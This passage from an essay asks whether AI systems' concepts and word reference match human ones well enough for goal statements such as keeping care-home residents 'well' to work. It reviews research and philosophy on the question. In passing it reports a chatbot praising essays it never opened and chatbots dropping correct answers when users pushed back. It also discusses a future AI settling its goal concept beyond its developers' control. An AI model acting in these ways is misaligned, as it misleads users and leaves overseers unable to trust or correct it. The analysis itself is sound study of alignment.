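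*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models rejected about 5 or 6 per cent of their own examples, about 17 per cent of their non-examples and 20 per cent of their lists of examples, though a single bad item is enough to make a list wrong. The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5 almost never contradicted itself about single examples or non-examples, whereas Mistral Large rejected most of its own non-examples. The most persistent failure involved explanations. Models were told to give a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, and they did no better than guessing when then asked whether the explanation was incomplete.

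These contradictions are not all random slips. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92 per cent of the runs agreed with the most common result for that test. If each result were a coin flip, the average would be about 69 per cent.

Consistency also doesn't make a model right. The same researchers looked at doctor-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. This is a correlation across only ten models, and it is considerably weaker without the test of incomplete explanations. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes involving that concept, so the result doesn't show that models hold particular wrong medical concepts and apply them consistently. It is still a good reason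 not to rely on a system's own checks of how it uses a word. Because the self-consistency tests need no outside labels, they also can't measure how often the newer models misapply words that they define correctly.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't use

Models sometimes fail to apply something they can state. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied this with short stories about what people know. Suppose the milk in a closed carton has gone sour, and a resident picks up the carton. One question is whether she knows the milk is sour, and another is what she will do next. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4 per cent of the first kind of question correctly, but only 28.9 per cent of the second. The second kind had two options, so guessing would have given 50 per cent, and the model must have systematically chosen the wrong answer.

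When the researchers reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2 per cent. Brief extra training on an answered question from the same scenario raised it to 69.7 per cent. Much of the original failure therefore came from the model not using information it could supply when asked. However, worked examples improved the same model's predictions to 66 per cent but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14 per cent. Saxena and colleagues warn that improvement with help doesn't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge beforehand.

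They tested three fairly small open models. Larger ones that reason before answering do much better on stories of this general type. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a version of Claude with reasoning switched on answered every question about one set of stories correctly. (Some of the tests in that study are famous, so models may have met them in training.)

The difference between explaining a word and applying it matters for goal statements because nobody will be there to remind the model. A care home system can have the concept of refusal, and the information that a resident can't hear the dinner bell, and still record that she refused dinner, so she goes hungry.

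### Guessing games

Games test whether a model can use concepts in situations it can't have memorised. In the board game Concept, one player picks a word or phrase and conveys it with clues from a fixed set of 118. For example, "building", "metal" and a flag that is blue, white and red lead to the Eiffel Tower. In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) gave seven models clues from real online games as text. People found the answer in 93 per cent of the English rounds with complete clues, and the best model found it in 39 per cent.

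That comparison is too harsh on the models. They had ten guesses, while the people had no limit and solved only 63 per cent of all rounds within ten. The best model solved 35 per cent of all rounds, so the gap is about half as large as the comparison suggests. The scoring also required an exact match, so synonyms counted as wrong. Most of the models could write only ten tokens, and the one reasoning model sometimes used up its 1,000 tokens before it reached an answer. All seven models date from between September 2024 and August 2025, so the results do not show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

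The game also tests much more than whether a player has a concept. A guesser needs to know the French flag, work out why the other player chose these clues, and abandon a bad idea. Models were bad at abandoning ideas and often repeated guesses that the prompt listed as wrong. They did even worse when the clues arrived step by step, as in the original game, even with as many guesses as the human players had used. Some of their guesses weren't buildings although the first clue was "building", but the models probably didn't lack the concept of a building. Their failures are more relevant to the selection premise, since a manager's brief instruction is also a clue that the system has to interpret by considering what the manager probably wanted.

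The game Undercover comes closer to testing a concept's boundaries. Players receive subtly different words, describe them, and try to infer from the descriptions who has which word. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, had models play it and found that their grasp of concepts varied widely between categories and did not strictly follow their general ability. This is consistent with the weak link between ability and human-like similarity judgments. However, a player can also lose through poor strategy, so a loss may not reflect a poor grasp of the concept.

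### Telling a different concept from a careless mistake

People who share a language also apply words differently. *Alignment Games* (2026) describes such differences as common when people work together and routinely resolved by talking. One misapplied word is therefore weak evidence about whether a person or a model has the concept, and the pattern of errors is better evidence.

Suppose a model misjudges 28 per cent of cases. If its errors are random slips and all the cases are equally hard, two separate runs will both miss a given case only 0.28² ≈ 8 per cent of the time. If the model is following a different rule, both runs will miss the same 28 per cent. In practice some cases are harder than others and cause more slips for everyone, so researchers should also check whether people get the same ones wrong. Errors that come from a different concept should also be predictable, like those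 of the person who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern. They should appear whether the model is sorting examples, writing its own or checking its work, and persist after a reminder and with more time to think.

GPT-4o's failed rhyme doesn't fit this pattern, because the model rejected its own poem. Llama's mistakes about behaviour were systematic, but a reminder removed many of them. Chlapanis and colleagues found a better candidate, the habit of explaining abstract words through other words. They expect it to persist with further scaling because it follows naturally from learning to predict text. But a model could have this habit and still classify every case correctly.

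Accounts of understanding differ on whether using a word correctly is enough for having the concept. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other calculates ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and scores 76 per cent. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in performance, so the first program understands falling better. On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, so the second program understands better because its formula represents how distance depends on time. For a goal statement, the difference appears in new cases, just as only the formula gives an answer for a time that nobody has recorded.

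The psychologists and philosophers who made that comparison also ask that claims of understanding specify which system is meant. Llama with a reminder and Llama without one are different systems, and their scores differ greatly. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, proposes borrowing tests that scientists devised for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. According to the speaker, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, so even a well-chosen set of these tests may not cover abilities that examiners could always take for granted.

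The care home manager could run a small version of these tests. She could describe sedated residents in several ways, ask the system to judge their comfort and to write its own examples of comfortable residents, and then repeat the questions after reminding it that a drugged person may be unable to complain. If the system sometimes called the sedated residents comfortable but corrected itself when reminded, it would have roughly the right concept but apply it unreliably. If it called them comfortable every time and defended that answer, its concept would differ from hers, even if it defined the word well.

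## Whether a language model's words refer to things in the world

Researchers nearly always use text to test whether a model can apply a word. Even if the care home's system judged a hundred written descriptions of sedated residents correctly, a sceptic could still say that it had only matched text with other text. That would not satisfy the reference premise, which requires the system's words and concepts to be about the residents themselves.

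A system that can write a faultless page on dehydration has inferential understanding of "dehydrated". Referential understanding connects the word with the people who are short of water. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes this distinction from the philosopher Diego Marconi and treats text-only tests as tests of inferential understanding. But "connects" is vague. A nurse who can recognize dehydration by sight has a different connection with it from a visitor who has only learned the word from a doctor. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether the visitor's kind of connection is enough for a word to refer.

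### The octopus on the telegraph line

Doubts about whether programs understand language predate language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules to match the characters with other characters by shape, and passes back fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that no program understands a language just by manipulating symbols according to their form.

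In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as written words. Meaning relates form to something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns the patterns in the signals well enough to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and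 sticks.

The story's prediction that such a system will fail when someone needs its words to be useful in an unfamiliar situation has not held up well. The octopus overheard two people chatting, whereas language models are trained on survival manuals, and a current model can give sensible advice about bears. That success doesn't refute the story's principle that learning from text alone doesn't connect words to things. An octopus that had read every survival manual would still never have met a bear, and perhaps its word "bear" would still refer to nothing. But the castaway would be just as safe either way, so it isn't obvious how much the principle matters to someone who wants help.

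### A map of the positions

Søgaard sorts the positions in this debate by asking whether models have inferential semantics, whether they have referential semantics, and where any reference comes from. These questions allow up to 16 combinations of answers. He finds defenders for five and adds a sixth of his own.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
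| Syntax only | No | No | None |
| Inference only | Yes | No | None |
| World models | Yes | Yes | Internal structure that matches the world |
| Chains of use | Yes | Yes | The history of the words in the training text |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Exchanges with people |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Internal structure and outside history |

He places Searle, Bender and Koller in the first row but suspects they would move to the second if pressed. Language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to guess what comes next, and guessing well requires some grasp of how concepts are related. A model that concludes from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle has to represent cars as vehicles in some way. If someone still calls this syntax, little disagreement remains.

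He begins his case for reference with an experiment in translation. Researchers train one network on English text and another on, say, German, without a dictionary or any translated sentences. The two networks arrange their words by similarity in much the same way. A program can therefore rotate one arrangement to fit the other, much as Studdiford and colleagues did with models and people, and build a dictionary by pairing the words that end up close together, such as "dog" and "Hund". Researchers have also found simple mappings between the representations in language models and those in models trained on images.

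Søgaard argues that if models learned only syntax or relations among words, nobody could extract a dictionary like this. Since people can, he concludes that models must have learned something more. His first premise is weak, because English and German speakers draw much the same inferences about dogs, so two networks that had learned only those inferences might still align. The mappings to images are better evidence, because an image model learns from pixels and not from what people say. But an image is still a representation. Søgaard allows for this by calling a link to some representation of the world *weak* reference and a link to the world itself *strong* reference, and he claims evidence only for the weak kind.

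An old objection is that matching structures are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that, given enough objects, one can always find relations among them with any structure one likes. Søgaard replies that the match here isn't trivial, since the measure of distance in a model is fixed in advance and people recognise many of the relations. He adds the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that a match must help to explain why the system succeeds, and cites studies in which models that more closely matched other languages or databases of facts also performed better.

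This might be enough to link "fever" with fevers, but it is harder to see how structure could link a name with one person. Two residents with the same age, illness and habits would occupy nearly the same place in any such map. Søgaard accepts that internal structure suits some concepts, such as colours, and that proper names depend more naturally on the history of their use.

### Reference without knowledge

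*Semantic externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Its standard cases come from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses these cases to argue that language models' words can refer to things in the world.

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water", but its chemical composition is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows any chemistry, speakers on both planets have the same beliefs about what they drink. Yet "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because these are the liquids that each population has been using the word for. When chemists later discover that water is H₂O, they learn something about water without changing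 what the word means.

Putnam's other case involves the many people who can't tell an elm from a beech and know nothing that would distinguish them. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", they have said something false. So "beech" must refer to beeches when they use it, even though nothing in their head singles out beeches. Putnam explains that they *defer* to people who know about trees, using the word for whatever those people use it for.

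Kripke described how someone can give a thing a name and others can learn the name from them, so that each new speaker joins a chain leading back to the thing. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only real belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

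The argument then runs as follows.

1. Referring to something doesn't require experience of it, true beliefs about it or an ability to recognise it. Luke has none of these.
2. It is enough to belong to a community whose use of the word traces back to the thing.
3. The text that language models learn from is not bare form. It consists of words that people have used to refer, and each word has a history.
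4. Language models belong to the community in the relevant sense.

If all this is right, "Peano" refers to Peano when a model writes it, and the octopus's lack of contact with bears doesn't matter. Mandelkern and Linzen argue for the first three steps and leave the fourth open. They think the way models converse supports it, and they ask readers to imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to chat about Peano, most people would accept that he was talking about Peano.

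But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out, and our readiness to accept that his words refer to things may depend on this. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a speaker may need some intention to use a word as others do. They add only that the requirement can't be very demanding, because small children meet it.

### What a chain of use leaves open

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that Kripke's account requires more than a chain of past uses. Each person who picks up a name also has to *intend* to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If a model can't have such an intention, the chain ends at the training data and doesn't extend to the model's words.

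Ostertag's more original objection is that a word's history is too coarse to fix what it refers to, even for people. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because H₂O was there when people used the word and XYZ wasn't. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen is part of every water molecule and so was always there too. Ostertag considers the answer that we defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water". He finds that what chemists call water varies with the experiment, so someone would have to explain which of their uses the rest of us defer to, and history alone can't settle that. He concludes that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference doesn't need deference, but he doubts both conditions hold.

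The oxygen problem is worse for "well" than for "water". Usually, when people have called someone well, that person was also up and about, eating, free of fever and telling others that they felt fine. The word's history connects it to all of these, so something else has to settle which one it refers to. The obvious candidate is what speakers know about how "well" relates to other words, such as that someone can feel fine and not be well. Language models have much of this knowledge. This favours Søgaard's combination of inside and outside factors over history alone.

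Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for proper names and natural kind terms like "water", but object to extending it further. In their view, words like "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts, which organise information from our minds and bodies, rather than to things in the world. Words like "here", "now" and "us" depend on the speaker's place, time and company, and a language model isn't situated in that way. They also observe that models don't process words as such. One of OpenAI's tokenisers splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it is unclear what natural history "lessness" could have.

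This last complaint proves little, because people also have to pick out words from a stream of sound. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound identical. The test is whether a listener or a model goes on to treat the right stretch as a word. The complaint about "love" is more serious for goal statements. The chains for "the residents" and "room 12" plausibly end in people and places, but the word "well" seems closer to "love" than to "water". If its chain ends in human concepts, a model's word might still inherit a connection to those concepts, and through them to whatever people apply them to, but it would lack the independent anchor in nature that makes the case of water so persuasive.

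Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to judge whether what models write is true. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, readers could not call the biography's mistakes false. They suggest saying that the text is *about* Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, but that the model does not refer to him.

### Whether words need someone who means them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an utterance has a literal meaning only if its producer has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

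Suppose Sita says "a bat is stuck in the window", believing that she has seen the animal, when everybody else present can tell that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that her statement was false, so "bat" must have meant the animal, and only her intention can have given it that meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and even within English a "boot" is footwear in Canada and may be part of a car in Britain. Something about the speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. It is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that one of them explains what she said, even if she never consciously thinks about which she means.

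Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing similar. A model breaks text into tokens chosen for efficiency, gives "bat" the same numerical code whatever it means, learns only to predict further tokens, and picks among likely ones partly at random. When we learn from what a model writes, they argue, it is because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result *ersatz meaning* and grant that it is often a good source of true beliefs.

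The claim about "bat" is true of the code a model starts with, but not of later processing. Stone and Stojnić explain that modern language models compute a new representation of each word from the words around it, so "bat" soon has a different representation after "cricket" than after "cave". These could count as two concepts, one of which explains the output.

Stone and Stojnić also reject the idea that meaning requires intention. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, producing the word "bat" without intending to. They require instead that an utterance use conventional forms, that these have the right causal history and that they fit into the discourse in the right way. They consider these conditions easy to meet, and a chatbot can meet them without having a mind. Much of their paper discusses a chatbot that praised essays it had never opened, and calling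 that praise false presupposes that it meant something.

The paper's main example is an instruction. A doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which says four, points at room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. At seven, the nurse gives the medication to Jane. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, though it wasn't what the doctor had in mind. If meaning had to match intention closely, the doctor's words would have meant nothing at all, which neither he nor the nurse would accept.

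Nearly all of this debate is about what models write, but a goal statement is something a model reads. The manager of the care home is a person with intentions, a location and a long history of speaking English. When she writes "Keep the residents of this care home well", her words refer if anyone's do, and "this" picks out her care home because she wrote it there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases in which a model's use of a word relies on a user's prompt. The reference premise therefore depends on whether the states inside the system that her words produce, and that steer what it does, are about her residents, rather than on whether the system's reports are meaningful in the strict sense.

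### What the states inside a system are about

Whether a system's words refer to things in the world may depend on what the system is for. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose view Søgaard lists as "chatbots only", holds that a system represents whatever it needs to represent to do its job. A plain language model's job is to continue text, so it needs to represent only text, but a chatbot whose job is to diagnose patients has to keep track of rashes. The chatbot has never seen a rash, but it can acquire the concept the way people acquire many of theirs, by adopting a word from others, relying on their reports and accepting their corrections. For example, someone who knows almost nothing about viruses can still use the word to ask a doctor about them.

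Søgaard thinks this view leads to absurdity. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that further training as a chatbot leaves every number in it unchanged. On this view, only the chatbot would understand English, even though it is identical to the original model. Anyone who found copies of both on the internet would have to look up their training histories to know which one understood. An externalist can accept this, since the people in the Twin Earth thought experiment are also alike in every relevant respect yet refer to different things. But the example does show that such a difference may have no effect on behaviour, so that residents would fare equally well in identical care homes run by either system.

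In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions. In some domains, training to predict text may favour states that track whatever the text describes, because tracking it improves the predictions. They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that translates commands for a robot gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves.

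These conditions give a less comfortable result for the care home than the argument from chains of use does. Suppose that developers trained the system to predict what nurses would write in the records. An internal state that is active for "dehydrated" might then have the function of tracking dehydrated people, or only of tracking entries that say so. While the records are accurate, nobody could tell which. The difference would appear when a nurse ticks the box for fluids although the woman in room 12 has had nothing to drink. If the system takes her dry lips and new confusion, mentioned elsewhere in the notes, as evidence that the entry is wrong, this suggests that it is tracking her condition. If it disregards these signs because the box is ticked, it is tracking the box. If no information about her reaches the system, it cannot detect that she needs water, even though its use of her name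 may still refer to her.

### What reference is worth to a goal statement

Externalism makes it easy for a model's words to refer to things, but reference that is easy to have may not be worth much. A gardener who can't tell elms from beeches can promise to water the elms, mean elms by it, and water the beeches. In the same way, a system's word "well" could refer to well-being while the system misidentifies who is well. Søgaard makes a related objection to externalism. Two models trained on the same text will have words with the same history, even if the models have learned different things. One may have learned to expect "door" in "Benny slams the…" because people slam doors, and the other because it associates doors with Benny. Even a model that had learned only that full stops precede capital letters would have words with that history. The history these models share, and any reference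 it gives their words, isn't what a manager wants from the system that looks after her residents.

Reference does provide a standard, though. The word "well" belongs to a language that other people speak, so the system's verdict on the sedated resident can be wrong, and someone can correct it. If "well" meant only what the system applies it to, the verdict couldn't be wrong. People also rely on others for words they only half understand, as when the gardener asks someone who knows trees.

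So it matters whether a model can defer, and "defer" has several meanings. Mandelkern and Linzen describe ordinary speakers as using "beech" for whatever experts take it to refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a weaker condition, which they reject as insufficient, on which speakers defer merely by having picked up the word from a community that uses it. Every language model satisfies that condition, but this doesn't help the woman in room 12. Butlin's more useful criterion requires a system to be disposed to stop applying a concept to something if it learns that experts don't apply it there. Søgaard answers that plain language models already do this, since training corrects them towards what authors write. But those models are deferring to a mass of past authors, few of them experts on the residents of this care home.

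*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) argues that behaviour is the right way to judge whether a model's words refer to things in the world. Nobody can inspect the link between another person's words and the world, so we credit people with referring to Paris when they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, explain how things are related, accept corrections and carry on the conversation sensibly afterwards. Rhee adds that even if a model's words inherit their reference from human use, this doesn't explain how that reference comes to guide what the model does. He doesn't think models refer as humans do, but the same signs can be used to test for deference.

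Suppose the nurse tells the system that the sedated resident isn't comfortable, because the drug only stops her from showing pain. If the system defers to the nurse about comfort, it should change its verdict on other sedated residents too, and change the medicine round as well as what it says. The change should outlast the conversation, which for most language models means someone has to store the correction or train the model on it. The system should also ask before acting when it has reason to think it understands the word poorly.

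The system should not accept every correction, though. A gardener who defers to a botanist about elms doesn't defer to a passer-by who is obviously guessing. Chatbots have often failed to make this distinction. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which chatbots abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. A system that drops its concern about dehydration because a visitor says that Grandma never drinks much is just being agreeable. To defer properly, it has to judge who knows better, and about what. A doctor is the authority on dehydration, but the resident knows better than the doctor whether she is lonely. No one is an authority on "well" as a whole in the way a botanist is on elms, so the system would sometimes have to defer to several people who disagree.

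The gardener example shows that reference in the externalist's sense isn't enough for a goal statement to point a system at what people mean. The nurse who medicated Jane shows that even following the words correctly may not be enough. Reference in this sense doesn't seem necessary either. Suppose Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's words have only ersatz meaning. A system will look after the residents no worse if its internal states reliably track their condition and it acts on those states as the manager hoped. For a goal statement to work, information about the residents has to reach the system, and the system has to use it as information about them, even when the records contradict it.

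## Where human and model concepts diverge in unusual cases

A system can track the residents' real condition and still call the wrong ones "well". The extension premise rules this out, but no number of examples can guarantee that the premise holds, a difficulty that predates AI.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke explained it with arithmetic in 1982. Everyone has added only a limited range of numbers. Suppose that one woman has never added a number larger than 56, and that she now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

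- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, but if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. She might reply that she was following a rule, such as counting two heaps together. The sceptic can say that by "counting" she meant something that differs from ordinary counting in the same way when the heaps are larger. She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, so knowing her disposition lets us predict what she will say without settling which answer is faithful to what she meant. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function she meant. Few philosophers accept this, but it is hard to avoid the weaker conclusion that two users of a word can agree on every case so far and differ on the next.

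A common reply, which draws heavily on the philosopher David Lewis, is that some categories are more natural than others and that learners favour the natural ones. Addition is simpler than quus, which has an arbitrary break at 57. If people and neural networks share this preference, they will both learn addition from the same examples, much as the natural-abstraction hypothesis predicts they will both learn the concept of a tree.

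The reply is less helpful for value words, because their rival meanings are often equally natural. Suppose the care home's system takes "well" to mean free of pain and distress, while the manager takes it to mean this and also being alert, occupied and in touch with other people. Neither concept has an arbitrary break in it, and English has ordinary words for both, so a preference for natural categories wouldn't favor either. The two meanings give the same answer for nearly every resident, since people in distress rarely enjoy much else and people with full lives are mostly content, but they give different answers for a woman who sits smiling all day because of a sedative.

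Most people would probably say she isn't well if the drug is only there to keep her quiet. But they wouldn't adopt a rule against sedation. A resident dying in pain may ask for it, and a mild sedative may leave another resident better off by anyone's standard if it lets her sleep properly for the first time in weeks. People's judgment depends on why she is taking the drug, what she wanted beforehand and what else the staff could do for her. The system's concept has to reflect all of these factors, including in combinations that no one has written about.

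In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives a more hopeful answer for a large class of new cases. He starts from the same gap, which is that a machine could be right about every preference someone has revealed and still be wrong about all the others. He has never had an opportunity to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either. He can infer this because people value most things for their effects on other things they value, such as their health.

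He writes the value of an outcome o as V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ), where r(o) is the outcome's intrinsic value and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x. Suppose the manager scores a case of flu at −50 and its absence at 0, and believes that a vaccine reduces a resident's risk from 20 to 8 per cent. Then the impact of vaccination is (−50 × 0.08) − (−50 × 0.20) = 6. A system that knew this much could predict what she would think of a treatment that doesn't exist yet. It could also infer that she would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, because the catastrophe would destroy so much that she already values.

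The sedated resident is a harder case because the system may know all the drug's effects, such as less distress and less curiosity, without knowing how much each matters for its own sake. The method has to get that value, r in the formula, from somewhere else. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when someone's preference rests on a false belief, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

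### What a person consults

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, imagines a future AI that has learned the concept "human flourishing" from language and has it as a goal. He expects the concept to be a loose bundle of associations between things that tend to occur together in ordinary life, as health, laughter, friendship and freedom might. These things may stop occurring together as the AI learns more, as the world changes, or as the AI considers plans that nobody has tried. For example, people might alter their own biology so much that their flourishing no longer matched "human" well. The AI would then have to settle which parts of the bundle it cared about, and its developers would have no control over how it did so. Byrnes thinks the result could be good, but that nobody knows whether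 it would be.

People's concepts are also bundles of associations, but according to Byrnes, people can draw on more than the associations when those associations conflict. Someone who wonders whether a strange new arrangement counts as flourishing can imagine it, notice that it attracts or disturbs them, and reason about why. A nurse may feel uneasy about the smiling woman before she can say what is wrong, and then realise that she had never thought of calm as enough. For a person, "flourishing" therefore points to their whole capacity for moral reaction and reflection, which grew out of innate human drives. An AI that had learned only the associations would lack that capacity.

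Nurses write about their unease, and language models learn to predict what they write. That is part of the answer, but the main question is whether a model can also predict reactions to arrangements that nobody has reacted to yet.

One reader who replied to Byrnes thought he underrated how well models already do this. The reader guessed that if Byrnes spent a day thinking about how the future might go, his moral judgments would be closer to those of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, than to those of most people who had done the same. With much longer reflection, people might converge, because they share most of their basic reactions. The reader gave about a 70 per cent chance that most people would then end up closer to Byrnes than the model would. All of this is guesswork, and the reader thought it would be a bad idea to let that model control the future. But the reply raises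 a fair point about the standard of comparison. If people differ from one another about unusual cases more than a model differs from any of them, there is no single human concept for the model to match.

### Leaving out the central feature

A system can also go wrong before it judges a case, by accepting a bad description of it. Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a preference for simplicity can't identify a person's values, made this argument in August 2026. He divides what people do in a new situation into roughly three steps: they notice that it doesn't fit their usual categories, select the concepts that matter in it, and weigh these to reach a verdict. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the last step, since they can discuss how any number of ethical theories would treat a case. But this discussion is useful only if the description includes the central feature. Someone can make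 a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound attractive, by choosing what to mention.

He adds that mistakes about values are harder to detect than mistakes about facts. A system can test a factual concept by making predictions with it, and change or drop the concept if the predictions fail. But it can't learn from any observation that it has extended "well" in the wrong direction.

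Armstrong's illustration adapts a story about Plato, who supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In the version Armstrong gave Claude 5 Fable, Diogenes was holding a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. Claude replied that the fellow was clearly human. It noted the similarity to the old story and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

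This was one informal trial with no human comparison, and its wording was loaded. "Fellow" normally means a person, and Armstrong agrees that people given only those features would probably also have said "human". One of his readers objected that the original audience could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. Armstrong accepted that a system with a good enough description of the scene would get this case right, but he expects such descriptions to fail in other unfamiliar situations. The trial illustrates a risk better than it shows how often that risk occurs. The same risk exists in ordinary settings such as a care home, where a note that reads "settled, no complaints, slept through" can be true of a sedated resident but omit the sedative. A system running the home would need to check the medicine chart even when the note reported no problems.

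### When a few letters change the meaning

The most direct experiment on whether models notice the feature that matters is by Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. The researchers suspected that the model had met many similar scenarios in training, so they took 30 of them and changed a few words, or sometimes one letter, to alter the meaning. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. These are some of the average ratings:

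| Original → reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.6 → −0.3 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
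| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.3 → 1.8 | 3.8 → 3.6 |

The correlation between each model's ratings and people's was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by about 1.25 points and did no better than the Llama model it was based on.

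The fall in the correlations exaggerates the change somewhat. People rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad, with an average at least 1.9 points from zero, so a model could score very highly just by telling the two groups apart. Many of the reworded scenarios fall near the middle, where this is not enough. People also disagreed more about them: the standard deviation of their ratings averaged about 1.6 points for the originals and 2.2 for the reworded versions. And some people seem to have skimmed too, since they gave a positive average rating to pushing a man in a wheelchair into traffic. (Perhaps they thought he wanted to cross.)

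None of this justifies GPT-4o-mini's rating of −3.8 for giving an old man a shave. The model seems to have responded to the familiar sentence and missed the change, which is close to what Armstrong fears. All four models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the study can't show how often current ones make this mistake. But it does show that models can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar cases and still disagree seriously on slightly altered ones, as the quus example would suggest.

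### How much people disagree

Courts often have to decide whether a word covers an unusual case, and in the United States they frequently ask how an ordinary speaker would understand the word. A standard example is whether a skateboard is a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Such questions have given researchers hard cases and data on how much people agree about them.

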